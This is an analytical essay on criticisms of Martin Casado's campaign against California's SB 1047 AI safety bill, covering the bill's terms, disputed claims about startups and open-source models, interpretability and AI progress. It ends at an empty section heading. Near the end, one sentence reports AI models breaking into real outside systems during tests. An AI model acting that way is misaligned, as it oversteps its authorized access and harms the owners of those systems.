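# Criticisms of Martin Casado's AI policy advocacy and his replies

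## Who Martin Casado is and what he argued about AI regulation

Martin Casado is an American computer scientist and a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a Silicon Valley venture capital firm. He leads its investing in infrastructure, the software and computing services on which other companies build their products. In 2024 he forcefully opposed SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Critics say that Casado and his firm overstated how much the bill would have burdened startups and developers of open-source models (models whose trained parameters anyone may download, run and modify). They also say that he dismisses the risk of an AI catastrophe too easily and argues from a financial interest.

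Casado came to AI policy from computer networking and security. He worked at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory from 1998 to 2003, where he ran large simulations of nuclear weapons and, after the September 11 attacks, turned to studying how an attacker might break into the networks that carried classified operations. Marc Andreessen (2016), in *Martin Casado*, a post announcing that a16z had hired him, traced his later career to noticing in that job that people could program computers to do new things, but not the equipment that connected them. Casado earned a doctorate at Stanford and in 2007 co-founded Nicira, a pioneer of software-defined networking, in which a central program decides where traffic goes instead of leaving the decision to each device. a16z was Nicira's first institutional investor. VMware, a maker of data-center software, bought Nicira for $1.26 billion in 2012, and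 Casado ran VMware's networking and security business before he joined a16z in February 2016. He still led the firm's infrastructure team in August 2026, when he told Dotan (2026), in *A16z’s Martin Casado*, that he had done almost 200 deals.

### What SB 1047 would have required

The bill's full name was the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, and its author was Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), defined a "covered model" as one whose training both took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a hundred trillion trillion) and cost more than $100 million at the average market price of cloud computing.

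The bill set a separate threshold for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new data. If a company fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spending more than $10 million, the result would have counted as a new covered model, and the company would have taken on a developer's duties for it. The developer of the original model would also have had to take reasonable care over the risks posed by derivative models, including unmodified copies and copies combined with other software. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the two computation figures, but the dollar figures would have changed only with inflation.

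Most of the duties applied before a model's release. Before training began, the developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse and be able to shut down the training and every copy it controlled. It also had to write a safety and security protocol describing how it would test the model, what safeguards it would use and when it would order a shutdown. The developer had to publish this protocol, with trade secrets and other sensitive details removed, and follow it. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. Reasonable care, a standard from negligence law, means taking the precautions a reasonable developer would take and doesn't require proof that harm is impossible. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm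 remained, the developer could not release the model.

Afterwards, developers had to submit a yearly statement of compliance signed by a senior officer, undergo a yearly independent audit from 2026, and report any safety incident to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours of learning of it. The bill also protected employees who reported violations and required operators of very large computing clusters to check the identity of customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

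"Critical harm" had a narrow core and one open-ended clause. It covered:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that led to mass casualties;
- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage;
- harm on the same scale from a model acting with little human oversight, where the same conduct by a person would be a serious crime;
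- "other grave harms" to public safety and security of comparable severity.

The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harm from a larger piece of software if the model had not materially contributed to the danger.

The bill gave the Attorney General the power to enforce these duties, including by seeking damages and court orders. An employee who suffered retaliation could ask a court for an injunction, but the bill gave the general public no new right to sue. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or an imminent threat to public safety, the civil penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30 percent for a later violation. For a model at the $100 million threshold, the maximum penalties were $10 million and then $30 million.

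### From introduction to veto

Wiener introduced the bill on February 7, 2024, and the state Senate passed it on May 21, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Legislators rewrote much of it in August, as the successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 1047* show. An earlier version would have created a Frontier Model Division, a new state office to which developers certified their compliance under penalty of perjury. The final version dropped the office and the perjury clause, and developers would have sent an ordinary statement to the Attorney General instead. The earlier version would have banned the release of a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it "can" cause or enable critical harm. The final version narrowed this to an unreasonable risk that it "will" cause or materially enable such harm. Legislators made the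 bill stricter in one respect, moving the first audits forward from 2028 to 2026.

The Assembly passed the amended bill on August 28 with 48 votes in favor, and the Senate gave final approval the next day. Newsom vetoed it on September 29. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered models based on their cost and size, although smaller, more specialized models might be just as dangerous, and that it did not account for whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. But he also disagreed that there was "no problem here to solve" and wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

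### Where Casado made his case

Casado was arguing against AI regulation of this kind before SB 1047 existed. On December 6, 2023, he submitted the *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (2023) to the AI Insight Forum, a series of meetings at which Chuck Schumer, then the US Senate majority leader, gathered outside views on AI. The subject that day was risk, alignment and "doomsday scenarios", but the great risks Casado listed were alarm about AI without data behind it, restrictions on open-source models, and rules that would slow American companies in their competition with China. He warned that licensing would give large incumbents a way to push startups aside. He also wrote that the industry had "solved" the problem of explaining how models reach their conclusions, a claim about interpretability research that critics have since faulted him for.

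Casado gave his fullest account of SB 1047 in *SB 1047 passes the CA house*, an hour-long podcast interview with Aarthi Ramamurthy and Sriram Krishnan released in August 2024, just as the Assembly voted. Krishnan, then Casado's colleague at a16z, told listeners that he opposed the bill but would try to present the other side's arguments, which he did at some length. They had recorded the conversation the week before, while amendments were still arriving. Casado said that the text changed "almost daily" and that he would therefore describe the bill's spirit rather than its letter, so what he said does not always match the version that reached the governor.

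In the same interview, Casado described himself as a lifelong moderate Democrat who disliked politics and had last spoken out about 25 years earlier, as a student, during the fights over cryptography, the internet and digital rights. He said he was speaking out again because he thought the lessons of those fights had been lost and the software industry was again in danger.

By the end of 2024 he was talking about stepping back. At a *Fortune* conference on December 10, he said that venture capitalists should have a voice in such debates without leading them, but that on SB 1047 "I was actually driving the conversation" (Brice, 2024, *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation*). Four days later *Fortune* published his essay *a16z partner Martin Casado* (2024), the most careful written version of his position. He was still discussing AI policy in August 2025, when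 he talked about Washington's shift from pausing AI to winning a race for it in *The State of American AI Policy* (Casado, Midha and Torenberg, 2025), a podcast from his firm.

### What he wants regulators to do

Casado argues that AI systems are software, and that software already has what he called, in the Krishnan interview, a "rich and robust regulatory regime", built up over 30 years. He does not say that AI should go unregulated, but he thinks any new rule should meet two conditions. It should fit with existing policy and the lessons behind it, and there should be evidence that the technology has changed the risks enough to need a new rule.

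He thought SB 1047 failed on both counts. On the first, he objected mainly to liability. At the *Fortune* conference he called the bill the worst of the hundreds of AI proposals then before American legislatures because it made developers liable, which he saw as breaking with 30 to 40 years of policy, though Brice also quoted him as saying that "maybe" such a change was worth making for AI. He also objected to regulating by size, and told Krishnan that limits on computing power had already proved "laughably bad" in the late 1990s. His *Fortune* essay lists task forces against internet crimes involving children and lawful interception of computer communications as past successes, and gives even export controls on chips some credit. It lists attempts to "regulate math" or to build back doors into phones and encryption as failures.

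The second condition is what he calls marginal risk. The term ordinarily means the danger a technology adds beyond what existing tools already allow. Casado used it that way with Krishnan, saying the bar is whether AI changes what someone can do "relative to software connected to a network". When Krishnan suggested that ChatGPT and the models behind it might be a paradigm shift, Casado replied that he meant a shift in the risks, not in the technology. Investors see new technologies constantly, he said, and nobody writes new laws for each one. The essay defines marginal risk more strictly, as a new class of risk that "requires a paradigmatic shift in policy to handle it". A technology could meet the first definition but not the second if it added some danger that existing law can handle.

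His model case is the early internet. Casado had helped create and teach a Stanford course on cybersecurity policy with William Perry, a former US defense secretary, and he recalled two good reasons at the time for thinking that the risks had changed. The first was what he called asymmetry. The more a country relied on networked computers, the more it had to lose from an attack on them, so a less connected enemy could strike without fearing the same in return. Under nuclear deterrence, by contrast, both sides faced destruction. The second reason was that attacks had already happened. In 1988 the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine across the internet, had knocked out thousands of computers. Even with these reasons for concern, Casado said, the rules that followed were more even-handed than what California was proposing for AI.

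He saw neither in AI. In August 2024 he argued that several years of experience with these models had produced no type of threat that existing software could not already pose. SB 1047 also included a comparison, since its definition of critical harm excluded information that people could find elsewhere. But that clause limited what developers would be responsible for once the law was in force, while Casado applies his test when deciding whether to pass a law.

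Casado instead proposed starting with research. He said he would fund a lot of work on marginal risk, and he aligned himself with Dawn Song, a Berkeley computer scientist who thought it was too early to make policy. But according to Brice, the proposal Song wrote with other academics also called for more transparency about how companies design and develop models and for better monitoring of harms after release.

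Casado told Krishnan that if the research looked likely to come too late, he would regulate applications. He named deepfakes, because of their possible political and social effects, and child sexual abuse material, where he wanted any use of AI to be "totally illegal". He also thought it worth asking whether a model might reveal someone's personal data. Part of his point was that none of these dangers depends on a model's size. By December he was less worried about deepfakes, and wrote in the *Fortune* essay that there had not been one meaningful example of them skewing the presidential election. His firm, a16z, has since adopted the distinction between regulating uses and regulating models as a slogan. The summary of *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, a later a16z podcast with Casado and two of the firm's policy staff, argues for rules on harmful uses rather than on the development of models,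 at least until marginal risks are better understood.

### The critics

Some critics of these arguments have answered Casado by name, while others have addressed a16z or the bill's opponents as a whole. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a long-running newsletter on AI, read SB 1047 clause by clause and defended it as a light-touch law. Wiener, the bill's author, publicly disputed what a16z and other opponents told startup founders about it. The journalist Garrison Lovely reported on the industry's campaign against the bill. Liron Shapira, a technology entrepreneur, hosts the podcast *Doom Debates*, where he argues with people who think the danger of human extinction from AI is small. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that has worked on the dangers of advanced AI for more than two decades. He and Nate Soares, the institute's president, wrote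 *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), and they expect superhuman AI built with anything like present methods to kill everyone.

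## What SB 1047 would have cost startups and open-source developers

Most of the statements about SB 1047 that critics call false came from Casado's colleagues at a16z and from Y Combinator, a startup incubator that organized a letter against the bill. Casado made a narrower case in the Krishnan interview. He said that a developer would face liability after a catastrophe if it had not followed "best practices" on safety, which is roughly what the bill provided. He objected that private companies would soon reach the $100 million threshold, and that the threat of liability would stop Meta and others from giving away the models that startups build on.

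Wiener (2024) answered Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz claim by claim on July 1 in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) replied on August 2 with a letter signed by its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy. The August amendments came after both letters, so it is fair to judge each claim against the bill as it stood when the claim was made.

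Mowshowitz's "Guide to SB 1047" was the most detailed defense of the bill, but it was not addressed to Casado. In *AI #78*, an August 2024 issue of his newsletter, he explained that the guide collected the arguments against the bill and deliberately left out who had made them. In the newsletter he accused a16z of "bad faith and outright false attacks", again without naming Casado. His replies apply to Casado only where Casado shared the argument being answered.

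### Proof of safety and prison

The claim that developers would have to prove a negative comes from Anjney Midha, another general partner at a16z. On June 19, Midha (2024) said in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* that developers would have "to prove that their models can't possibly be used" for hazardous purposes, and called this an impossible standard. He was wrong. As *Lies and deception*, which Lovely co-wrote, pointed out, the text at the time required "reasonable assurance" and stated that this "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". Six weeks later, a16z made a different and better objection in a letter that quoted the same definition and complained that it was too vague.

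Lovely's article slightly overstated its case by saying that the bill had "only ever" asked for reasonable assurance. Under an early version, a developer could avoid many of the duties by making a "positive safety determination" before training. To make it, the developer had to consider dangers that would appear only after someone had fine-tuned the model, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. Midha's complaint fits that version better, but a developer that could not make the determination could still train its model if it met the duties. The early text also counted a capability as hazardous only if the harm would be "significantly more difficult" to cause without the model.

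Y Combinator made the strongest claim about prison, writing in its letter that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". This was false, because perjury requires a statement that the speaker knows to be untrue, and failing to anticipate misuse does not meet that test. Midha's post was more imprecise than false. In the introduction he correctly connected jail with misrepresenting a model to the state, but he then said that no rational founder would "risk jail time or financial ruin" to advance AI.

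In its August letter, a16z made a narrower case for the worry. The bill would have required company officers to swear to how much harm a model might do and how likely their safeguards were to fail. a16z argued that officers would fear prosecution over judgment calls, and that their lawyers would tell them to list every conceivable danger, which would make the filings useless. The point about excessive disclosure is plausible, and a16z cited research on financial reporting in which analysts made worse decisions once disclosures passed a certain volume. Legislators then removed the perjury clause, and Casado did not mention prison in his interview.

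### The shutdown duty

Y Combinator also wrote that the "kill switch" and the safety tests "could function as a de facto ban on open-source AI development". A developer cannot switch off copies of a model that other people have downloaded. Wiener replied that the duty to shut down a model had never applied to copies outside the developer's control and that a recent amendment made this clear.

a16z correctly noted in its letter that the bill's definition of a shutdown limited derivative models to those the developer controlled, but put no such limit on the covered model itself. The final text applied the limit to both. It also counted an unaltered downloaded copy as a derivative, so a developer that released a model openly had no duty to shut down other people's copies. Lovely's article cites an op-ed by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, whose company a16z had funded, as an example of others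 repeating the claim that the shutdown requirement would devastate open source.

a16z had two further complaints about the switch. One was that a developer cannot know before training whether a model will be covered, so every model would need one. But nobody spends $100 million on computing by accident, and the final text valued the computing at prices when training began. The other was that hackers might trigger the shutdown. That is a real security problem, though a company that runs a model on its own machines can already turn them off and already has to protect that ability. Casado raised neither point with Krishnan.

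### Which startups the bill would have reached

Casado and a16z both said startups would fall under the bill, and Wiener denied it. The bill covered any company that crossed its thresholds, whatever its age or headcount, and had no exemption for startups as such. The version a16z was answering, as amended on July 3, already set both a computing threshold and a cost threshold for training, according to the definition quoted by the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024). Wiener conceded in his letter that very heavy fine-tuning would count too.

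That concession gave a16z its best argument. In the July version, fine-tuning a covered model with 3 × 10^25 operations created a new covered model, regardless of cost. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, that much fine-tuning would cost about $30 million, which some startups could afford. The August amendments added the $10 million floor. But a16z used the wrong evidence for its point, citing three existing models above 3 × 10^25 operations, from Google, Meta and OpenAI, none of which was a fine-tuned version of a covered model.

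It also claimed that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law. The final text does not support this, since a startup that spent $1 million on computing to adapt a covered model would have had none of those duties.

Midha and a16z both expected the thresholds to cover more companies every year, because computing gets cheaper and models keep growing. They would have been right about a limit on computing alone, but the bill also exempted any model that cost less than $100 million to train, however many operations it took, and the state agency had no power to lower that figure. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, had shared the worry that a fixed limit would eventually cover everything, but according to Mowshowitz, he said the later versions had resolved it. The bill could still have reached more companies if they spent more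 on training, and Casado said he worked with several private companies that would soon do training runs of that size.

Midha also objected that nobody knew how to count the $100 million. He asked whether it included data, researchers' salaries, human feedback and earlier training runs. A California Assembly committee analysis dated June 18, the day before his post, answers most of this. The figure meant the cost of the computing power used in training, at average cloud prices, and excluded data and salaries. Whether earlier runs counted was harder to settle, and Casado based his best-known example on that question.

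His example was a startup that has worked on one model for five years, raised $130 million and spent 80 percent of it, or $104 million, on GPUs, the chips used for training. He called it "a pretty modest startup", at about its third large round of funding.

The company crosses the $100 million threshold only if nearly all of that computing counts toward a single model. The margin is $4 million, so spending 4 percent of its computing budget on anything else, such as another model or serving customers, would put it below the threshold. If a tenth of the budget went to abandoned training runs and those did not count, the figure would be $93.6 million. The final text did not say whether they counted, so Casado's complaint about ambiguity was fair. His case is also helped by the bill's use of cloud rates to price computing, because a company that bought its own chips and used them for years might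 have been treated as spending more than it did.

Casado left out the bill's computation threshold, which had to be met along with the cost threshold. To get 10^26 operations from $104 million, the startup would need about 9.6 × 10^17 operations per dollar. A chip that sustained 400 trillion operations a second would have to rent for about $1.50 an hour or less. In 2024 the leading training chips generally cost more than that, and the older chips of a five-year project would have delivered fewer operations per dollar. So the bill probably would not have covered the startup in 2024, but might have within a few years as prices fell.

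Casado introduced his claim that $100 million is not a lot for a startup as a "fairly biased view", and accepted that people might say a company of that size is no longer a startup. That objection is reasonable. The typical startup would not have had to comply with SB 1047, but a few well-funded private companies would have, and Wiener was wrong to rule that out.

### New liability

Wiener told founders that the bill added almost nothing to the liability they already had. He wrote that anyone harmed by a model could sue its maker under ordinary tort law, while SB 1047 let only the Attorney General sue, and only "if a catastrophe then occurs". Andreessen Horowitz replied that contracts between software companies and their users usually block negligence claims over purely financial losses. The bill would add yearly audits, large penalties and court orders to shut down or delete a model, which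 could cut off startups that depended on it.

On this point a16z was closer to the bill's text than Wiener was. His description was too mild for the July version, since one of the main August changes narrowed the state's power to act before any harm had happened. Even after that change, the Attorney General could ask a court for an injunction against a developer that was not taking reasonable care. a16z also complained in the letter that auditors had no agreed benchmarks and that rivals could obtain confidential safety documents through public-records requests. The final text exempted safety protocols and audit reports from such requests.

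a16z's evidence that companies would leave California was weaker. It cited moves by Apple, HP and Tesla, and the loss of technology jobs in San Francisco and San Jose, all of which came before the bill. Wiener answered that leaving would be pointless because the bill applied to any developer doing business in the state. But a16z was right that the text contained no such condition, and the final definition of a developer didn't either. How far the law reached beyond California would have been a matter for the courts. Neither letter put a dollar figure on compliance.

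### Whether Meta would have stopped releasing models

Casado's more important argument was that the bill would hurt startups even if it covered none of them, because they depend on open-source models from large companies. He said those companies would stop releasing the models if they faced liability, reporting duties and unclear rules. He told Krishnan that this applied "today", because Meta's training runs already cost more than $100 million.

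This was probably wrong about Meta's existing models, since the bill did not cover a model on cost alone. Wiener wrote in July that no publicly released model had reached 10^26 operations. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a group behind the bill, still said in August that nobody had seen one that had. The argument does have force for Meta's next generation of models.

The bill formally treated open and closed models alike, except that its shutdown requirement was less strict for open ones. The duty to take reasonable care over derivative models was the difficulty for open developers. Unlike a company that sells access to a model, one that publishes the parameters can't watch for misuse or withdraw the model, and users can remove the safeguards. Mowshowitz credits the policy analyst Dean Ball with recognizing that releasing a dangerous enough model might itself count as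 negligent.

Mowshowitz asked in response why a duty of reasonable care should slow anyone down unless they had been planning to be careless. That is a good answer to a company that wants to release something dangerous, but it works less well for a careful company that cannot predict what a court will later call reasonable. Meta earns nothing directly when someone downloads a free model, so even a small legal risk might persuade it not to release one. Both sides are guessing about how large the effect would have been.

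Casado cited one precedent, saying that Meta had held back a model in the European Union because of "similar legislation". Meta did withhold a multimodal model, one that handles images as well as text, but the legislation was not similar. Meta blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment, and its specific difficulty was whether data-protection law allowed it to train on Europeans' data. It released its large text-only model in Europe that same summer. a16z's letter added that Apple had delayed AI features in Europe, but Apple's dispute was over a competition law for large technology platforms. Both cases support the general point that companies hold products back when the rules are unclear, but neither involved liability for catastrophic harm.

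### Who would set the standard of care

Casado also thought that a flexible standard would favor the companies with the most money to spend on safety. Anthropic, the AI company that had proposed many of the August amendments, "invests a ton in safety", he said. In his view, courts would treat its practices as the standard, so companies without its money would be liable for falling short. He compared this with the GDPR, Europe's data-protection law, which he believes helped the large social networks because startups could not afford to comply.

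The final text gives his argument some support. A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care would consider whether the developer's safety protocol was "inferior, comparable, or superior" to those of developers of comparably powerful models. Krishnan similarly feared that people would use the safety plans against open-source developers whose plans looked less thorough.

Casado described Anthropic's proposal as "best effort", but the bill required reasonable care, which is a lower bar. Courts would have compared a developer with others building comparably powerful models, but under the bill that comparison was "relevant but not conclusive". They would also have considered whether the developer had followed its own protocol and how seriously it had investigated the risks. As Mowshowitz noted, reasonable care weighs costs against benefits, so a precaution that only Anthropic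 could afford would not automatically bind everyone. Casado's argument is strongest for the smallest company above the threshold, which would have had to explain in court why it did less than a much richer rival.

### Dean Ball's case against the bill

The most serious criticism from outside the venture capital firms came from Ball, whom Lovely's article credits with arguing in good faith. Mowshowitz had accused Ball of reading an early version of the bill in the most alarming way possible. In Hyperdimensional's *A Rebuttal to Zvi Mowshowitz*, Ball replied that he had read it as written and saw no other practical way to analyze a proposed law.

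That version had no $100 million minimum for training costs. It covered any model that matched the performance of one trained with 10^26 operations, even if it had taken far less computing. Open models had already caught up with GPT-3.5, OpenAI's earlier system, and Ball expected them to catch up with GPT-4 too. Companies like Mistral, a French startup less than a year old and probably with fewer than 50 employees, would then have the same duties as Meta. The bill had lighter requirements for models derived from existing ones, but Ball thought this would help little if nobody could lawfully release the original.

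He also warned that a developer who wrongly certified a model as safe risked four years in prison for perjury, though he doubted the provision could stand, since making a mistaken prediction is not the same as knowingly lying. Later amendments addressed both the perjury objection and the one about performance.

Ball's argument about enforcement still applied after the August changes. Mowshowitz had said that officials do not enforce laws to the letter and would use common sense. Ball asked whose common sense it would be. He argued that agencies stretch their powers, that politics shifts, and that a young company can go bankrupt in the litigation that settles what a law means. The final bill left a lot to this kind of judgment, including what care was reasonable and what counted as "other grave harms". Ball still opposed it. Mowshowitz concluded that Ball would have opposed any similar California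 bill, but that does not answer the question about discretion.

### What California passed instead

Newsom signed a successor, SB 53, on September 29, 2025. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* calls it the first enforceable framework in the United States for the most advanced AI systems. Large developers must write and follow protocols for managing catastrophic risk, publish transparency reports about their models and report regularly to the state, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025). Wiener, who wrote both bills, calls SB 1047 a liability law and SB 53 a transparency law, according to *Landmark laws for AI transparency*.

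The new law omits most of what Casado had objected to. Its most extensive duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so a startup that had raised $130 million would almost certainly be exempt from them. It imposes no duty of care over derivative models and does not forbid releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk.

a16z objected anyway. Collin McCune, its head of government affairs, said SB 53 put startups at a disadvantage and that states should target harmful uses, "not dictate how technologists build technology". With the revenue threshold in place, the complaint about startups is much weaker than it was against SB 1047. The law also comes close to something Casado had asked for. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, call it a blueprint for "evidence-generating transparency measures", and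 a lack of evidence was one of his main reasons for opposing new rules.

Predictions of what SB 53 would cost differed widely. Anthropic said it would only formalize what it and other companies already did, according to Semafor's *How California’s AI safety proposal could pose more risks*, while the law firm ZwillGen warned that it might require an overhaul of existing practices. The law took effect in January 2026, and few figures on its actual cost are public.

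Low compliance costs under SB 53 would not prove that SB 1047 would have been cheap. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance and relies on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions, whereas SB 1047 required an outside audit every year. Later open releases also can't test Casado's prediction about Meta, because SB 53 left out the liability he expected to stop such releases.

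## Whether Casado dismisses catastrophic risk without good reason

Casado objected to SB 1047 because of what it would cost, and also because he thought nobody had shown that the dangers it addressed were real. Critics say he has been careless about those dangers, and their clearest example is a sentence about interpretability.

### The "black box" claim

Supporters of AI safety rules often call AI models "black boxes", because researchers can see the numbers inside a model but mostly can't explain why those numbers produce a particular answer. In 2023 a16z told President Biden in a letter that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue". The firm later repeated the claim to the UK Parliament. Yudkowsky and Soares quote the passage in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

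Casado repeated the claim almost word for word to the Senate forum that December, writing that recent advances "have now solved this problem, ensuring the integrity of open source code models". His argument depended on this claim. He had just explained that open-source software is safer because thousands of people read the code and find its flaws, but an open model consists mostly of billions of numbers, which nobody can read the way a programmer reads code. If the black-box problem was unsolved, the comparison with ordinary software was much weaker. It still partly holds, because outsiders can run experiments on an open model that they can't run on a closed one. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Casado in mid-2024 for Cognitive Revolution's *AI Safety Regulations*, said that even committed safety advocates thought the release of Meta's Llama 3 had helped for that reason.

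Neel Nanda, who runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, said almost any machine-learning researcher should have known a16z's statement was false. He called it "not within the bounds of reasonable misinterpretation". When pressed, Casado acknowledged that the claim wasn't true. Lovely reported this in June 2024, along with a similar admission from the programmer John Carmack, who had signed the letter to Biden. Carmack said he "hadn't proofread" the letter and didn't care much about that issue.

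Yudkowsky and Soares complain that, as far as they know, neither a16z nor any of the signatories asked the two governments to correct the record. Casado's statement, including the sentence, is still on Schumer's Senate website. Admitting a mistake to critics does little to inform legislators who received the claim as expert evidence.

The claim was also wrong by a wide margin. A year after Casado's statement, Yudkowsky applauded a demonstration in which researchers at Transluce, an independent research lab, investigated why a small version of Llama said 9.11 was bigger than 9.9. Some of the most active parts of the model were associated with the September 11 attacks, and with dates and Bible verses, in which 9.11 comes after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed those parts, the model answered correctly. Yudkowsky pointed out that the same repair would have been trivial in a five-line program.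 In 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work", a line quoted in Tech Policy Press' *The Black Box Myth*.

Casado still makes a weaker version of the claim. "We kind of know how they work," he told Sriram Krishnan in August 2024, meaning the general mechanism by which models turn text into predictions. That is defensible, but it is a different kind of knowledge. *If Anyone Builds It* compares it to describing the atoms in a car's differential to explain how the differential lets two wheels on one axle turn at different speeds.

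### Size and danger

Casado's most specific complaint about SB 1047's thresholds was that a model's size has nothing to do with how dangerous it is. He told Krishnan there wasn't "a shred of evidence" of a connection. He said he could probably spend $1 million training a model on classified information to do something very dangerous, while a $100 million model might be totally benign.

Both examples are plausible, but they show only that size is an imperfect guide. The bill used size to decide which models developers had to test. A developer whose $100 million model proved harmless could have released it, although it would still have had to do the testing and paperwork. The small dangerous model is a more serious problem, because the bill would have missed it, and Newsom made a similar objection in his veto message. That is a reason to add rules for small models, but it doesn't justify leaving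 large ones untested.

There is good evidence that size affects capability. Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, points to more than a decade of support for scaling laws, which predict how general ability grows with computing power. Casado relied on the same laws when he told Labenz that each further improvement takes about ten times as much computing. More ability does not always mean more danger, but Krishnan's case for checking only the largest models needs just the modest assumption that a dangerous new ability will probably appear first in the most capable ones.

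Casado could have made a better argument from a point he raised with Labenz. He said companies can train cheaper models on a leading model's outputs, so followers catch up quickly. If he is right, an ability that first appears in models above a size threshold will soon appear in models below it. Testing the largest models would then give early warning of a danger but would not contain it.

When Krishnan brought up neurotoxins, Casado went further and suggested that larger models are safer. He said general models "do basically averaging", so they can't invent a weapon. He cited Vijay Pande, a Stanford professor and fellow a16z partner, who had examined a supposedly new AI-designed neurotoxin and found that all its components were already highly toxic. Pande compared it to building an airplane that doesn't work. But Casado said a small model trained on sensitive data could create "novel weapons,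 for sure".

Casado concedes a lot by accepting that some AI models could create new weapons, because his case against new rules rests on AI having added no new type of threat. He may have meant that nobody had used AI this way yet. Averaging is also less of a safeguard than he implied, because a model could enable an attack without inventing anything, for example by explaining how to make a known poison and correcting a novice's mistakes.

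He had been more careful with Labenz earlier that summer. He described the transformer, the design behind today's language models, as a kind of smoothing that gets less accurate where data is scarce, and said this limits but doesn't rule out new results. Labenz gave the example of Evo, a model trained to predict the next letter in the DNA of bacteria and the viruses that infect them. Researchers altered a gene and measured how much this lowered the probability Evo assigned to the sequence that followed. A sharp drop suggested that the organism needed the gene to survive, though nobody had trained Evo to identify such genes.

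Casado answered with the phrase "distribution in, distribution out," meaning that a model learns the patterns in its data. He readily agreed that in science those patterns can include laws of nature, and that computers can then make predictions no person could. He doubted only that a model good at biology would be good at anything else. That doubt does not address the concern of people worried about biological weapons, who think a model only has to be good at biology to be dangerous.

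### Whether progress levels off

Krishnan asked Casado whether the trend would continue in a chart by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that showed each generation of GPT models improving on the last. Casado said that extending the line was how economists think. He said network speeds, processors and memory had all seemed likely to improve forever, but all had followed a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises steeply and then flattens. He thought AI progress was already flattening: "these things are slowing down." He allowed that systems can start to improve again after "new fixes".

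He gave Labenz a deeper reason, which was that the world is "heavy-tailed", meaning that most of the distinct situations a system can meet are rare. If a company's chatbot answers 90 percent of requests for computer help, but nearly all of those are for password resets, people still have to handle many of the other kinds of problem. His main example was self-driving cars. He said that two decades and almost $100 billion after an early breakthrough, they still had costs three times worse than Uber's. So when Labenz asked whether an AI assistant in 2027 could book a trip from an invitation, Casado predicted that such systems would get "80% there" and that people would then redesign websites to suit them.

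Labenz agreed that the curve would eventually flatten, but he expected it to flatten above human ability. Casado thought this was impossible for a general system, because the universe is too complicated to simulate. Labenz replied that people don't simulate the universe either. They look at what is around them and choose a next step, and a machine might choose better. Casado answered that acting in the physical world does require simulation, and that in language, models would be good at only some tasks. But people somehow cope with a heavy-tailed world, and Casado gave no reason why a machine couldn't learn to do the same.

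Shapira (2024) bases his criticism on this point in *Liron Reacts to Martin Casado's AI Claims*, a response to the Labenz interview that runs more than two and a half hours. In his view, Casado expects only gradual progress because he sees AI as little more than statistical models and simulations. Shapira instead defines intelligence as the ability to hit "tiny high-value targets in exponentially-large search spaces". A winning chess strategy or a working drug, for example, is one of very few good options among a vast number of bad ones. On this definition, a system's intelligence depends on how reliably it finds such options, whatever mathematics it uses.

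Casado and Shapira disagree less than they seem to. Casado told Labenz that AI can become very good in areas with fixed rules, such as chess, because the rules narrow the search. They disagree about whether the same methods will work outside those areas. Shapira thinks they will, and that the result could be human extinction.

Casado's reading of the moment was wrong. OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, within weeks of the Krishnan interview. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of difficult questions from many academic fields, was 8 percent when Phan and colleagues (January 2025) published *Humanity's Last Exam*. Anthropic (November 2026) reported 74.2 percent in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The newer model could use tools, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable, but different test conditions can't plausibly explain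 a gap that large. Models also progressed outside exams. Anthropic (September 2026), in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, described its models breaking into real outside systems during tests.

None of this refutes the idea that progress comes in S-curves, since o1 could count as one of the "new fixes" Casado allowed for. But if rapid progress can resume within weeks, a slowdown is no reason to relax, and the idea is not much use for policy.

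Shapira released his episode again in May 2026. Shapira (2026), in *I Called Out a16z Partner (Martin Casado) for Downplaying AI Capabilities*, says his 2024 claims have been "aging well". He is right about the pace of progress, but neither exam scores nor break-ins during tests can settle his claim about extinction. Casado was not present for the original episode, and Shapira mentions no reply from him in the notes to either release.

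### A threat that nobody specifies

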